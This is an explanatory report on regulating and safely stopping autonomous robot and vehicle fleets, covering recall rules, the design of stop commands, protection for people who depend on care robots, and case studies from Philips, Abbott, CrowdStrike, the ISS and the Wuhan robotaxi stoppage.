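The DMV may also immediately suspend cars covered by an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's freeway recall of 19 November apparently covered its whole fleet and had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the DMV could probably have suspended every Waymo car in California, but it restricted only freeway driving. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to delay filing a recall until they have a remedy, because filing earlier exposes them to suspension. The federal five-day filing deadline only partly limits this delay, since it runs from the manufacturer's own decision that a defect exists.

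To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no numerical test for this and no deadline for the DMV's answer.

A restriction in the permit is harder to remove. The company has to apply for an amendment with an updated safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicles are safe) and at least 25,000 miles of testing for an ordinary car. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that in 25 days. This extra work gives companies a reason to keep their own precautions informal.

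The rules also bar a manufacturer from letting a car that someone else owns or leases drive itself on public roads until it has the available updates. An owner who ignored an update would therefore lose the self-driving function, whereas an owner can ignore an ordinary recall notice and keep using the car as before.

Local emergency officials have a narrower power that works much faster. They can send a message that closes an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that a company whose cars violate the closure may have its permit restricted or suspended. The official decides how long the closure lasts, so the company can't reopen the area early.

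### European and UN rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation will cover most new warehouse and delivery robots sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall machines that don't comply. Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. Robots already in use don't have to be redesigned.

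The EU's AI Act was going to add direct requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. Under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's section on human oversight. Article 14 of the Act calls for people to be able to halt a system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The list of provisions in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* does not include Article 20, under which a provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. This omission matters little because the Machinery Regulation has a similar duty.

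The list also omits Article 26, which requires companies that use a high-risk system to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This may be a more serious gap, because these operators are usually the first to notice a problem with a robot. Workplace safety law will still apply to them. How much protection remains will depend on acts the Commission has not yet written, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes.

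Two other sets of rules affect a repair but don't require a stop. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of its reporting duties. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe security incident, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also tell affected users, which could give an operator its first good estimate of p. The act excludes most cars, medical devices and certified aircraft, because they have their own rules.

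UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in countries that apply it, including EU members but not the United States. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing updates, and a vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an update fails. If an update changes something that the authorities approved, the manufacturer may have to wait for a new approval before releasing it, even if the update is an urgent correction.

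### The US listing of foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for sale in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. The order, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), followed a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely.

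The listing extends well beyond humanoids and four-legged robots to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. The definition excludes road vehicles, drones, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial arms, although foreign drones are listed separately. A robot assembled in the United States also counts as foreign-produced if domestic parts make up 65% or less of its component cost. Most of the example fleet could fall under the definition. Whether the attending robots do depends on whether they are regulated medical devices.

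According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing generally keeps new models from getting the approval they need for import or sale, but shops can keep selling approved models and owners can keep using their robots. The listing therefore doesn't stop any deployed robot, including any Unitree robot that still has the Bluetooth flaw.

However, it could have blocked repairs. Under rules that took effect in December 2025, manufacturers can't use the normal procedure for modifying approved equipment, including updating its software and firmware, once that equipment is on the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows updates to previously approved robots until at least 1 January 2029 if they reduce harm to consumers, including updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep the robots working.

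An operator with foreign robots can get a security fix today. It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that mainly adds abilities, such as a more capable AI model. If the waiver ended without a replacement, a manufacturer could have a fix ready but no lawful way to supply it. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reported in November that the FCC's permanent rules on previously approved equipment were still pending.

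Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC granted Intel the first such waiver for a robot in early November, covering foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Replacing a faulty fleet with a new foreign model requires an exemption from the Department of War. The first two went to the lawnmower maker Husqvarna and the warehouse robot maker ANSCER in September, according to Mondaq's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, so this route won't help an operator who needs replacements quickly.

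### The dispute over a central stop command

An operator can stop all 1,000 robots in the example fleet within seconds by sending one command. If 25 technicians had to switch the robots off by hand instead, taking three minutes to reach and stop each one, the job would take two hours. The average robot would run for about an hour before someone reached it. If every robot had a fault that does $10,000 of expected harm a day, the expected harm during the shutdown would be about $430,000.

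One objection to a fleet-wide stop command is that anyone who steals or misuses it can stop the fleet. This kind of access has leaked before. A vulnerability gave anyone with the right key full remote control of Unitree's Go1 robots through a cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). A single outsider also gained access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. A mass stop can itself be an emergency, and China froze robotaxi permits after a mass stop in Wuhan.

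It is better to keep the stop command and limit what a thief can do with it. Removing the command would leave most of this risk in place, because an intruder could still disable every robot, or do worse, through the update channel of any fleet that accepts over-the-air updates.

Using separate keys to stop robots, restart them and sign software gives the most protection for the least delay. A thief with only the stop key can halt the fleet but can't restart it or install anything. Stopping takes no longer than before. Restarting might take half an hour more while someone fetches the other key, which costs about $8,000 in lost service.

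Requiring two people to approve a stop prevents some mistakes and makes misuse harder, but it delays every genuine stop. If finding the second person takes five minutes and all 1,000 robots have the fault described above, the delay causes about $35,000 of expected harm. A mistaken stop costs about $17,000 in lost service if two people can reverse it within an hour. Two-person approval then pays only if it prevents more than two mistaken stops for every genuine one. If the typical genuine stop is a precaution with a 10% chance of a fault, the expected harm from the delay is only $3,500, and preventing about one mistaken stop for every five genuine ones is enough.

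For warehouse robots, one trained person should probably be able to order the stop, while two have to approve the restart. The 20 attending robots should have a separate stop command that needs two people, because stopping them can hurt someone immediately. The robots themselves should check for both approvals. If only the central service checks, an intruder who controls it can skip the second approval.

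A log should record who used the command, when and why, and those people should not be able to edit it. The stop must not depend on the log, so if the log server is down, each robot should still stop and keep its own record.

Local override lets a person beside a robot stop it when the network is down, or move it out of the way after a central stop. Someone has to walk to each robot, so it is too slow to be the main method for a large fleet. It should also allow only slow movement under a person's control, because staff under pressure could otherwise use it to put unchecked robots back to work. California requires driverless car companies to have remote staff who can immobilise a car or let an emergency worker move it, and who answer emergency workers within 30 seconds.

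### A template stop order

A written stop order prevents later arguments about what was stopped and what would justify a restart. The operator should decide at the beginning what evidence a restart will require, before losing income tempts it to accept less. The order also needs a review date, but the robots should never restart just because that date has passed. The entries below cover the incident in which one robot in the example fleet drove into a shelf.

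| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time of order | 09:40, 3 March |
| Scope | All 800 warehouse robots and 180 hospital delivery robots, all functions |
| Exceptions | The 20 attending robots, which work off the network with a carer present |
| Reason | A robot's log contains commands that nobody recognises. An intruder may control the central service. Estimated chance that any given robot is affected: 10% |
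| Who decided | Duty safety manager. The head of operations reviewed the order at 09:52 |
| Who must act | Operations staff send the command. Site managers confirm that every robot has stopped. The manufacturer preserves its server logs |
| Evidence required for release | Investigators have found the source of the commands and closed the route. Engineers have tested the software image against the fault. Each robot has passed identity, software, state and behaviour checks |
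| Who may release | The safety manager and head of engineering together, plus any regulator that has issued its own order |
| Review date | 15:40 the same day, when technicians should have inspected 75 robots, then every 24 hours. Robots stay stopped if nobody holds the review |

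## Protecting people who depend on the machines

The example stop order exempts the 20 attending robots because stopping one could hurt somebody immediately. Before stopping them too, the operator has to find out who relies on each one, how long they can manage without it and what will replace it. Most of this work has to happen before an intrusion, because nobody can do it properly in the first minutes after one.

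### The dependence inventory

A dependence inventory is a list of every person and process that relies on each unit. For each unit, the operator works through five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that relies on the unit, either directly or through something it supplies, such as power, oxygen, medicine or alarms.
2. Record the tolerable interruption, which is the longest that each of them can go without the unit before harm becomes likely.
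3. Name the substitute, such as a particular carer, a spare machine or a manual hoist.
4. Test the substitute while the unit is still working.
5. Release the unit for shutdown only after the substitute has taken over.

A clinician should decide how long an interruption a patient can tolerate, since an engineer can't judge that. Entries for the example fleet might look like this, with invented times.

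| Who relies on the robot | What the robot does | Tolerable interruption | Substitute | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person on a ventilator | Reconnects the breathing tube if it comes loose | 2 minutes | A trained carer in the room | The carer reconnects a practice tube against the clock |
| A person who can't turn over in bed | Turns them to prevent pressure sores | 2 hours | Two carers with a hoist | The carers do one turn while the robot stands by |
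| A patient on bottled oxygen | Brings full cylinders | 4 hours, the time left in the current cylinder | A porter with a trolley | The porter fetches one cylinder from the store |
| A ward waiting for urgent medicine | Brings it from the pharmacy | 30 minutes | A porter | A timed run at the busiest hour |
| A person at risk of falling | Passes fall alarms to nurses | 5 minutes | A separately wired alarm | A nurse sets off the alarm with the robot offline |

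The substitute has to start within the tolerable interruption and continue until the stop ends. A carer who takes 12 minutes to get there arrives too late for someone who can manage for only two minutes without the machine. A relative may be able to cover one night, but probably not the ten days that the example fleet needs for reinstalling and checking.

The operator should test every substitute rather than a sample. If each of 20 substitutes has a 95% chance of working, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will work.

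The inventory also goes out of date as patients move and staff leave. If one entry in 20 changes each week, about half the entries will still be right after three months.

If a robot is already hurting someone, the nearest person should stop it without waiting for these steps and take over its tasks by hand. A card beside each attending robot should therefore list its essential tasks, how to do them manually and whom to call.

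### Indirect dependence

Indirect dependence on machines is easy to miss, but cyberattacks on hospitals have exposed examples of it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review of case studies and social media posts, describes how networked laboratory fridges failed, which affected supplies of blood products. Paging systems and electronic doors also failed, and staff lost track of patients when the bed monitoring system went down. At Dax General Hospital in France, staff could no longer trace which surgical equipment they had sterilised, so surgeons had to cancel operations. Many of these examples come from social media, so they are better evidence of what can fail than of how often failures happen.

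An operator can look for people who depend on a robot by asking staff what they would do if it disappeared, and by reading a month of its logs to see whom it served. It can then withdraw one robot for an hour at a quiet time, with someone ready to bring it back immediately. This test can miss jobs that come up only at night or once a week.

The substitutes need the same scrutiny. If porters receive their instructions over the network that the operator plans to shut off, they will stop getting them when the robots stop.

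### How dependence grows unnoticed

When a hospital first buys delivery robots, it usually still has trolleys and porters who know the routes. A year later the porters look underused, so a manager doesn't replace those who leave. Someone clears out the trolleys to make room for chargers, and new nurses never learn the old way of ordering medicine. Each decision is reasonable because the robots nearly always work. Together they shorten the time the hospital can manage without robots, though nobody decided to accept that risk.

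Suppose a hospital's robots make 600 deliveries a day and a porter can make 30 in a shift. Replacing the robots would take 20 extra porter shifts a day. If the hospital can find only five, it can make 150 deliveries, and somebody has to decide which quarter of the work matters most, which is much easier to do before a shutdown.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that hospitals often prepare poorly for downtime procedures, the manual methods staff use when computers fail. They also cite earlier research linking these procedures to more medical errors. Paper forms are therefore a weak substitute if nobody on the night shift has ever filled one in.

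The inventory should record when someone last did each job by hand, and the operator could count a substitute as missing if nobody has practised the job for six months. Drills to keep people in practice are cheap. If carers take over from all 20 attending robots for an hour every three months, the operator loses 80 robot-hours a year, worth about $1,300 at the example fleet's rate, and the carers' time will cost more than that.

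### A recall without enough replacements

In June 2021 Philips recalled ventilators and the CPAP and BiPAP machines used to treat sleep apnoea, in which the airway collapses during sleep. CPAP machines hold the airway open with a constant stream of air, while BiPAP machines vary the pressure. Philips Respironics (2026), the subsidiary that made the devices, attributes the recall to user reports and initial tests of a sound-deadening foam, which could break down into particles and chemicals that users could inhale or swallow. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide according to the FDA (2024), though Belkora, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*, put the number at about 5 million.

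Philips initially told sleep apnoea patients to stop using their machines. Doctors objected that untreated apnoea is also dangerous, and by mid-November the company had added advice to consult a physician. The FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021) told people with ventilators at home not to stop or change their use before talking to their health care provider. It warned that some patients might have no alternative, and that for them continuing could be the smaller risk. Australia's regulator also warned that stopping suddenly could cause immediate harm, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine reported.

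The FDA suggested that ventilator users ask about adding a filter, but had no evidence at the time that filters were safe and effective for this purpose. A filter could catch particles but not all the chemicals, and might restrict the flow of air. An untested safeguard on a robot can cause similar trouble. For example, a speed limit could leave the robot too slow to catch someone who is falling.

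Philips didn't have enough replacement devices and planned to supply them first come, first served to patients who registered. That favours people who hear about a recall early and are well enough to fill in a form. In March 2022, nine months after the recall, the FDA ordered Philips to notify users because the company's efforts had been inadequate. That month, the FDA's *Updates about Philips Respironics CPAP, BiPAP, and Ventilator Recalls* described a new strategy for prioritising some patients. The agency had earlier passed on doctors' concerns about patients with no adequate alternative.

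The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, combined its equipment records with a list of veterans receiving disability payments for sleep apnoea, which gave it more than 1.2 million people to contact. The recall affected 725,145 of its patients' devices. The agency considered allocating replacements by lottery or first come, first served, but chose to go by clinical need, as Belkora and colleagues describe. It invited patients to appointments instead of ranking them from their records, because doctors needed to know things the records left out, such as whether a patient had seen foam debris or used an ozone cleaner, which can make the foam break down faster.

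Philips took far longer than planned to repair and replace its DreamStation sleep apnoea machines. In September 2021 it expected to finish within about 12 months. That same month the FDA added more breathing machines to its list of devices in short supply, and it removed such machines in stages, in July and October 2023. Philips also overstated its progress. Its website gave a total of 2.46 million new devices and repair kits, but this included kits sent to its own repair centres. An operator should count a substitute only once it is in place and working for the person who needs it.

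Some repaired machines had new faults. Philips gave certain reworked DreamStations incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, according to the FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls Certain Reworked DreamStation CPAP, BiPAP Machines*. These machines could deliver the wrong prescription, use factory settings or provide no therapy, without warning the user. Philips recalled 1,088 of them in the United States and had received 43 complaints, but no reports of injuries or deaths. It told patients to keep using them until someone corrected the settings or sent a replacement. In some reworked ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet.

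The serial-number error could easily happen with robots. If a technician accidentally swaps two care robots' identities while reinstalling them, one could have lifting settings for a 50 kg person while caring for someone who weighs 90 kg. Before a robot touches anyone, a carer should compare its settings with that person's care plan.

### Updating a machine that someone is using

Doctors have to update a pacemaker while it is in the patient's body. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that Abbott's pacemakers had a security flaw that would have let a nearby attacker send them commands. Abbott (2017) released new firmware that August, and over the next two years doctors updated about 406,000 implanted pacemakers and defibrillators.

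The update takes about three minutes, according to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019). The doctor holds a wand over the implant while a computer called the programmer sends the new firmware. During the transfer, the implant runs in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats a minute. If the implant is a defibrillator, it can't deliver shocks during this time. The implant then returns to its previous settings. If the programmer detects a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, it blocks the update because the patient may be about to need a shock. The doctor can try again once the rhythm is back to normal.

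Complications of any type followed 0.032% of the updates. The numbers of patients below are calculations from Abbott's percentages.

| Complication | Share of updates | Approximate number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | 81 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness or breathlessness | 0.007% | 28 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Additional surgery | 0.004% | 16 |
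| Any complication | 0.032% | 130 |

The rate was 0.050% for pacemakers and 0.011% for defibrillators. A few defibrillators with an existing hardware fault couldn't leave backup mode, and surgeons removed some of them. Abbott was planning new programmer software that would detect the fault before starting the update.

Doctors achieved these good results in favourable conditions, without having to update every patient in one night. CISA reported that Abbott's medical advisers recommended discussing the update at the next regular appointment. For patients who depend on constant pacing, they suggested doing the update at a clinic with temporary pacing and a replacement device ready. Doctors were also supposed to save the settings first, then confirm afterwards that the settings hadn't changed and the implant had left backup mode, according to Fornell (2017). A rushed update during an attack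 could go worse. Abbott also compiled the figures itself, and may not have heard about every brief dizzy spell.

Attending robots could have a similar blocking rule. A robot should refuse to start an update while it is holding someone or while an alarm is sounding. A small, separate program could also lower a person gently and call for help while technicians replace the main software. Without this backup, the person needs a substitute for the robot throughout the reinstallation, which takes two technician-hours in the example fleet rather than three minutes.

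The operator can't assume its complication rate will be as low as Abbott's. If technicians update all 20 attending robots without a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A carer should therefore be in the room for every update, even after a run of successes.

### How long the substitute has to last

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair them one at a time. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some US hospitals noticed little effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Failures at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals, another example of indirect dependence.

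Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured the disruption by scanning hospitals' internet connections, which they were already doing to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours, their system checked which of a hospital's internet addresses responded. They counted a disruption when the number responding fell at least two standard deviations below its level over the previous two weeks. Separate scans every two and a half hours checked the connections that hospitals use to share patient records. The researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%.

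In the address scans, 58% of the affected hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48. The researchers looked at what 1,098 of the disrupted services did and judged that 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers hadn't asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows and CrowdStrike's software, or whether they were really down. This criticism is fair for any one hospital's result. If the number of responding addresses followed a normal distribution, about 50 of the 2,232 hospitals would cross the threshold by chance in each round of scans.

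Chance can't explain most of the disruption, though. The address scans alone flagged 553 hospitals, and the record-sharing connections had 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. The true number of disrupted hospitals could be higher than 759, because the scans could miss systems in the cloud or behind firewalls. The study included only hospitals with Epic's patient-record software, and it didn't measure harm to patients.

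Recovery times are more useful than the number of hospitals for planning substitutes. About four in ten of the services whose recovery the address scans timed took more than six hours to recover, so a substitute that lasted six hours would have run out too early. Disruptions from deliberate attacks tend to last much longer. Hospitals that have to use manual procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for an average of more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. An operator that doesn't yet know whether it faces a bug or an intruder should plan for substitutes to last weeks.

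### When leaving is difficult too

The crew of the International Space Station had fewer options than a hospital, which can send patients elsewhere, when the station's Russian computers failed on 13 June 2007. The computers controlled the station's thrusters and ran equipment that included an oxygen generator and a carbon dioxide scrubber, according to *Station teams scramble to resolve computer glitch* (Harwood, 2007). Ten people were on board, including the seven-person visiting crew of the space shuttle Atlantis.

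The crews were in no immediate danger. American gyroscopes could hold the station's orientation, and thrusters on the shuttle Atlantis could take over when the gyroscopes reached their limit. The crews also had plenty of oxygen, food and water, Harwood reported. Steering could be interrupted for less time, because Atlantis was due to leave within days and could extend its stay by only about a day. Engineers therefore studied using rockets on docked Russian spacecraft to hold the station's orientation after the shuttle left, according to SpaceNews.

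A message from NASA (2007) to the crew described five teams working on the problem. They were looking for the cause, finding other ways to steer, keeping oxygen and other essentials going, deciding what would force the crew to leave, and working out how long Atlantis could stay. A dependence inventory requires much the same work, but the teams were doing it after the failure.

Some of the effects were indirect. Spaceflight Now reported that the Zarya module lost power because its solar panels could no longer follow the sun, and that controllers switched the crew's Soyuz lifeboat to its own power supply as a precaution. *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station* reported that the Zvezda module warmed up while its cooling was off. The three resident crew members could have gone home in the Soyuz, but NASA also had to study whether it could undock if the station was turning, so their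 escape might have depended partly on the system that had failed.

By 15 June two cosmonauts had restored two of the three channels in each computer by using cables to bypass what seemed to be a faulty power switch, according to NASA's *STS-117*. NASA reported that all six channels were working the next day and that controllers planned to keep two on standby. NASA still kept Atlantis at the station until Russian controllers showed on 18 June that the station could hold its orientation again, and the shuttle left the next day. The oxygen generator restarted only on 21 June, NASA said. A robot operator should likewise keep the substitute in place until the repaired machine has done its real job.

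The three channels in each computer were supposed to back one another up. But a single "power off" line ran to all three, and corrosion caused a short circuit that shut them all down, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). Controllers had also become used to losing some backups. NASA's station manager said it was not uncommon to run on one channel of each system, and the station had been doing so the day before the complete failure.

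Most people with attending robots can get help much faster than an astronaut can. Someone on a ventilator in a flat with a broken lift is closer to the astronaut's position, so the inventory should also include how each person would get out.

### Rotating four spares through 20 robots

If the operator of the example fleet has four spare attending robots, it can reinstall and check all 20 robots in use without depriving anyone of a machine. Four technicians first vet the four spares, which takes two hours. They then swap these for four robots in use, vet the robots they have removed, and use those for the next swap.

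| Hour | What happens | People with a vetted robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians start vetting the four spares | 0 |
| 2 | First exchange | 4 |
| 4 | Second exchange | 8 |
| 6 | Third exchange | 12 |
| 8 | Fourth exchange | 16 |
| 10 | Fifth and last exchange | 20 |
| 12 | Technicians finish vetting the last four robots, which become the spares | 20 |

During each exchange, the old robot stays in the room until the new one has completed a real task, such as turning the person in bed. The people whose robots pose the greatest danger should get replacements first, because those at the end of the list spend ten hours with an unchecked robot.

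The schedule doesn't include time for travel or handover. If each exchange takes half an hour, the last one starts at hour 12 and ends at hour 12.5. If one of the first four removed robots fails vetting and needs a long repair, only three are available for each later exchange, and the last exchange moves from hour 10 to hour 14.

With only two spares, the work would take ten exchanges, the last at hour 20. Eight spares and eight technicians would bring the last exchange forward to hour 6. If a spare could otherwise earn $400 a day, keeping four idle costs $1,600 a day.

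The plan doesn't work if the spares share the fault. If the defect is in the software image, technicians could follow the schedule perfectly and all 20 people would still have a checked robot with the same defect after ten hours. The operator has to correct and test the image before the ten-hour schedule begins.

Shared faults also make spares less useful in ordinary use. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of failing on any day, and so does its spare. Both fail on about one day in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but on one day in 100 if the same defect causes both.

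Keeping the spares on an earlier software version helps if the fault is new, although that version may have security flaws that a later one fixed. A spare from another manufacturer offers better protection, provided it doesn't use the same AI model, but carers have to learn to use two machines. Keeping the spares switched off and away from the fleet's network helps protect them from an intruder, but someone then has to charge and test them regularly.

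If none of the spares is safe, people have to provide the care. Round-the-clock care for 20 people takes 480 carer-hours a day, or 60 eight-hour shifts. At $40 an hour, that costs $19,200 a day, or about $540,000 in total if engineers need four weeks to correct the image. The operator will probably find the money more easily than 60 trained carers a day. Four safe spares would reduce the need to 48 shifts, and the operator should allocate them by clinical need, as the Veterans Health Administration did.

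### When there is no substitute

Sometimes nobody can take over from a robot, and stopping it would be more dangerous than letting it run. The operator can then keep it working under human supervision, disconnect it from the network or limit what it does. The best choice depends on the suspected fault.

Having a person watch each robot is suited to faults that the watcher can see developing and has time to interrupt. If a robot arm moves at one metre a second and the watcher takes a second to press the stop button, the arm travels a metre first. Slowing the arm to a tenth of that speed cuts the distance to 10 centimetres. The watcher also has to be able to hold or support the person in the robot's care until help comes. Watching 20 robots takes 60 shifts a day, the same as caring for 20 people by hand, so it makes sense only when the watcher can't do the robot's whole job. Watchers also lose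 attention during long shifts with nothing to do.

Disconnecting a robot protects it if the danger comes from an intruder in the central service or from other infected robots. It doesn't protect against malicious code already on the robot or a defect in the software image. It also cuts off remote staff and any alarms that travel over the network, and a robot whose AI model runs in the cloud can't work offline. The operator needs to have tested the robot offline before relying on this option. There is a precedent in medical devices, since Abbott's 2017 release included the ability to disable network connectivity features.

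Limiting functions works when the fault affects a task that the person can do without. A care robot might stop fetching things from the kitchen but continue to turn someone in bed. Similarly, the backup mode in Abbott's pacemakers keeps the heart beating at a fixed rate without the more refined settings. Even a well-designed limited mode can be unpleasant, as complaints of discomfort from Abbott's patients show, so people should try it before they need it.

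The operator can combine these measures. After the suspected intrusion in the example fleet, the attending robots work disconnected from the network, with a carer present. If the cause turned out to be a defect in the lifting software, it would make more sense to reconnect the robots and forbid lifts, provided carers could do the lifting with a hoist.

It can be right to keep a suspect robot running even when the fault could kill. Suppose stopping the robot would give a person who depends on it a 1-in-50 chance of dying each day, and there is a 10% chance that the robot is faulty. If death is the only harm counted, the break-even rule favours stopping only if a faulty robot would have more than a 1-in-5 chance of killing the person each day. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the person's doctor can estimate the risk of stopping the robot better than the operator can. The person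 should also have a say, because they bear both risks. The operator should review the decision every day and stop the robot as soon as a tested substitute is in place.

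## Stopping the machines safely and isolating them

Once the people who depend on the robots have working substitutes, the operator can send the stop command. Its effect depends on the machine. A conveyor belt is harmless without power, but a humanoid falls over, and a driverless car that stops in a fast lane endangers its passengers and everyone behind it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes how these stops affect an arm.

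| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm follows its planned path until it stands still |
| 2 | It stays on | The arm stops under control with power still available |

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. A motor that still has power can start again if the controller fails or an intruder sends it a command.

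A category 1 stop suits most robots better than a category 0 stop because the machine brakes smoothly and is less likely to drop what it is carrying. But it needs a working controller, and an intruder may have changed the program that does the braking. A timer in separate hardware can limit this risk by cutting the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the robot has stopped.

### Why a walking robot falls

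A four-wheeled robot stays upright without power because its centre of mass is above the area between its wheels. A walking humanoid's centre of mass is outside its supporting foot for part of each step, and the robot catches itself with the next step. Even when it stands still, its motors correct its lean many times a second. If the power goes off, its knees fold, or, if its joints have brakes that lock without power, it topples over without bending.

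Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because it can make a humanoid fall. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres hits the floor with about 550 joules of energy, as much as a 20 kg toolbox dropped from 2.8 metres. The fall takes about a second, so a person next to the robot has little time to move.

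Cutting the power to every robot can also be expensive. If the 800 warehouse robots in the example fleet were humanoids that fell when they lost power, and one fall in five did $5,000 of damage, repairs would cost $800,000. That is as much as the whole fleet earns in two days.

A humanoid therefore needs a category 1 stop in which it sits or kneels before the power goes off. If that takes three seconds, someone whose hand is caught in its grip has to wait that long to be freed. The designer could have the arms let go first while the legs keep balancing, but this won't work if the balance controller has failed. As a last protection, people should stay at least two metres away from a suspect humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall.

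The industry has been slow to solve this. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, said at a trade show that humanoids lacked a basic emergency stop button, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so a final version is unlikely before mid-2028.

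The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a hospital corridor or someone's home. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and a revision of it was in the approval stage in June. China is planning mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety, and opened the plans to a week of public comment on 3 December 2026 (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). Until these standards take effect, an operator should ask the manufacturer what each model does when it loses power, and then watch one lose power on a padded floor.

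When a driverless vehicle can't continue its trip, it should stop in a stable state called the minimal risk condition, which engineers have to choose. A car can stop in its lane within seconds, without a map or a network connection. Stopping at the roadside is usually much safer, but more of the car's systems have to be working for it to find a space and drive there.

### The Wuhan stoppage

From 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan received a series of calls about robotaxis that had stopped in the middle of the road and couldn't move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. In a notice, the police blamed a suspected system failure and said that all the passengers had got out safely (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis*). They did not say how many cars had stopped, and said that the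 investigation was continuing.

The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), later put the number at 80 to 100 and reported several rear-end collisions. Police said in their notice that nobody was hurt, but did not mention collisions.

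Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of heavy passing traffic. Customer service didn't answer his calls. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, which suggests that this car, at least, could still drive.

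According to press accounts, the cars stopped because they lost contact with the central service. Phoenix reported that the break in communication triggered a "minimal risk" routine that made the cars stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a communication failure rather than a fault in the driving software. His inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a shared software defect can also stop every car at once.

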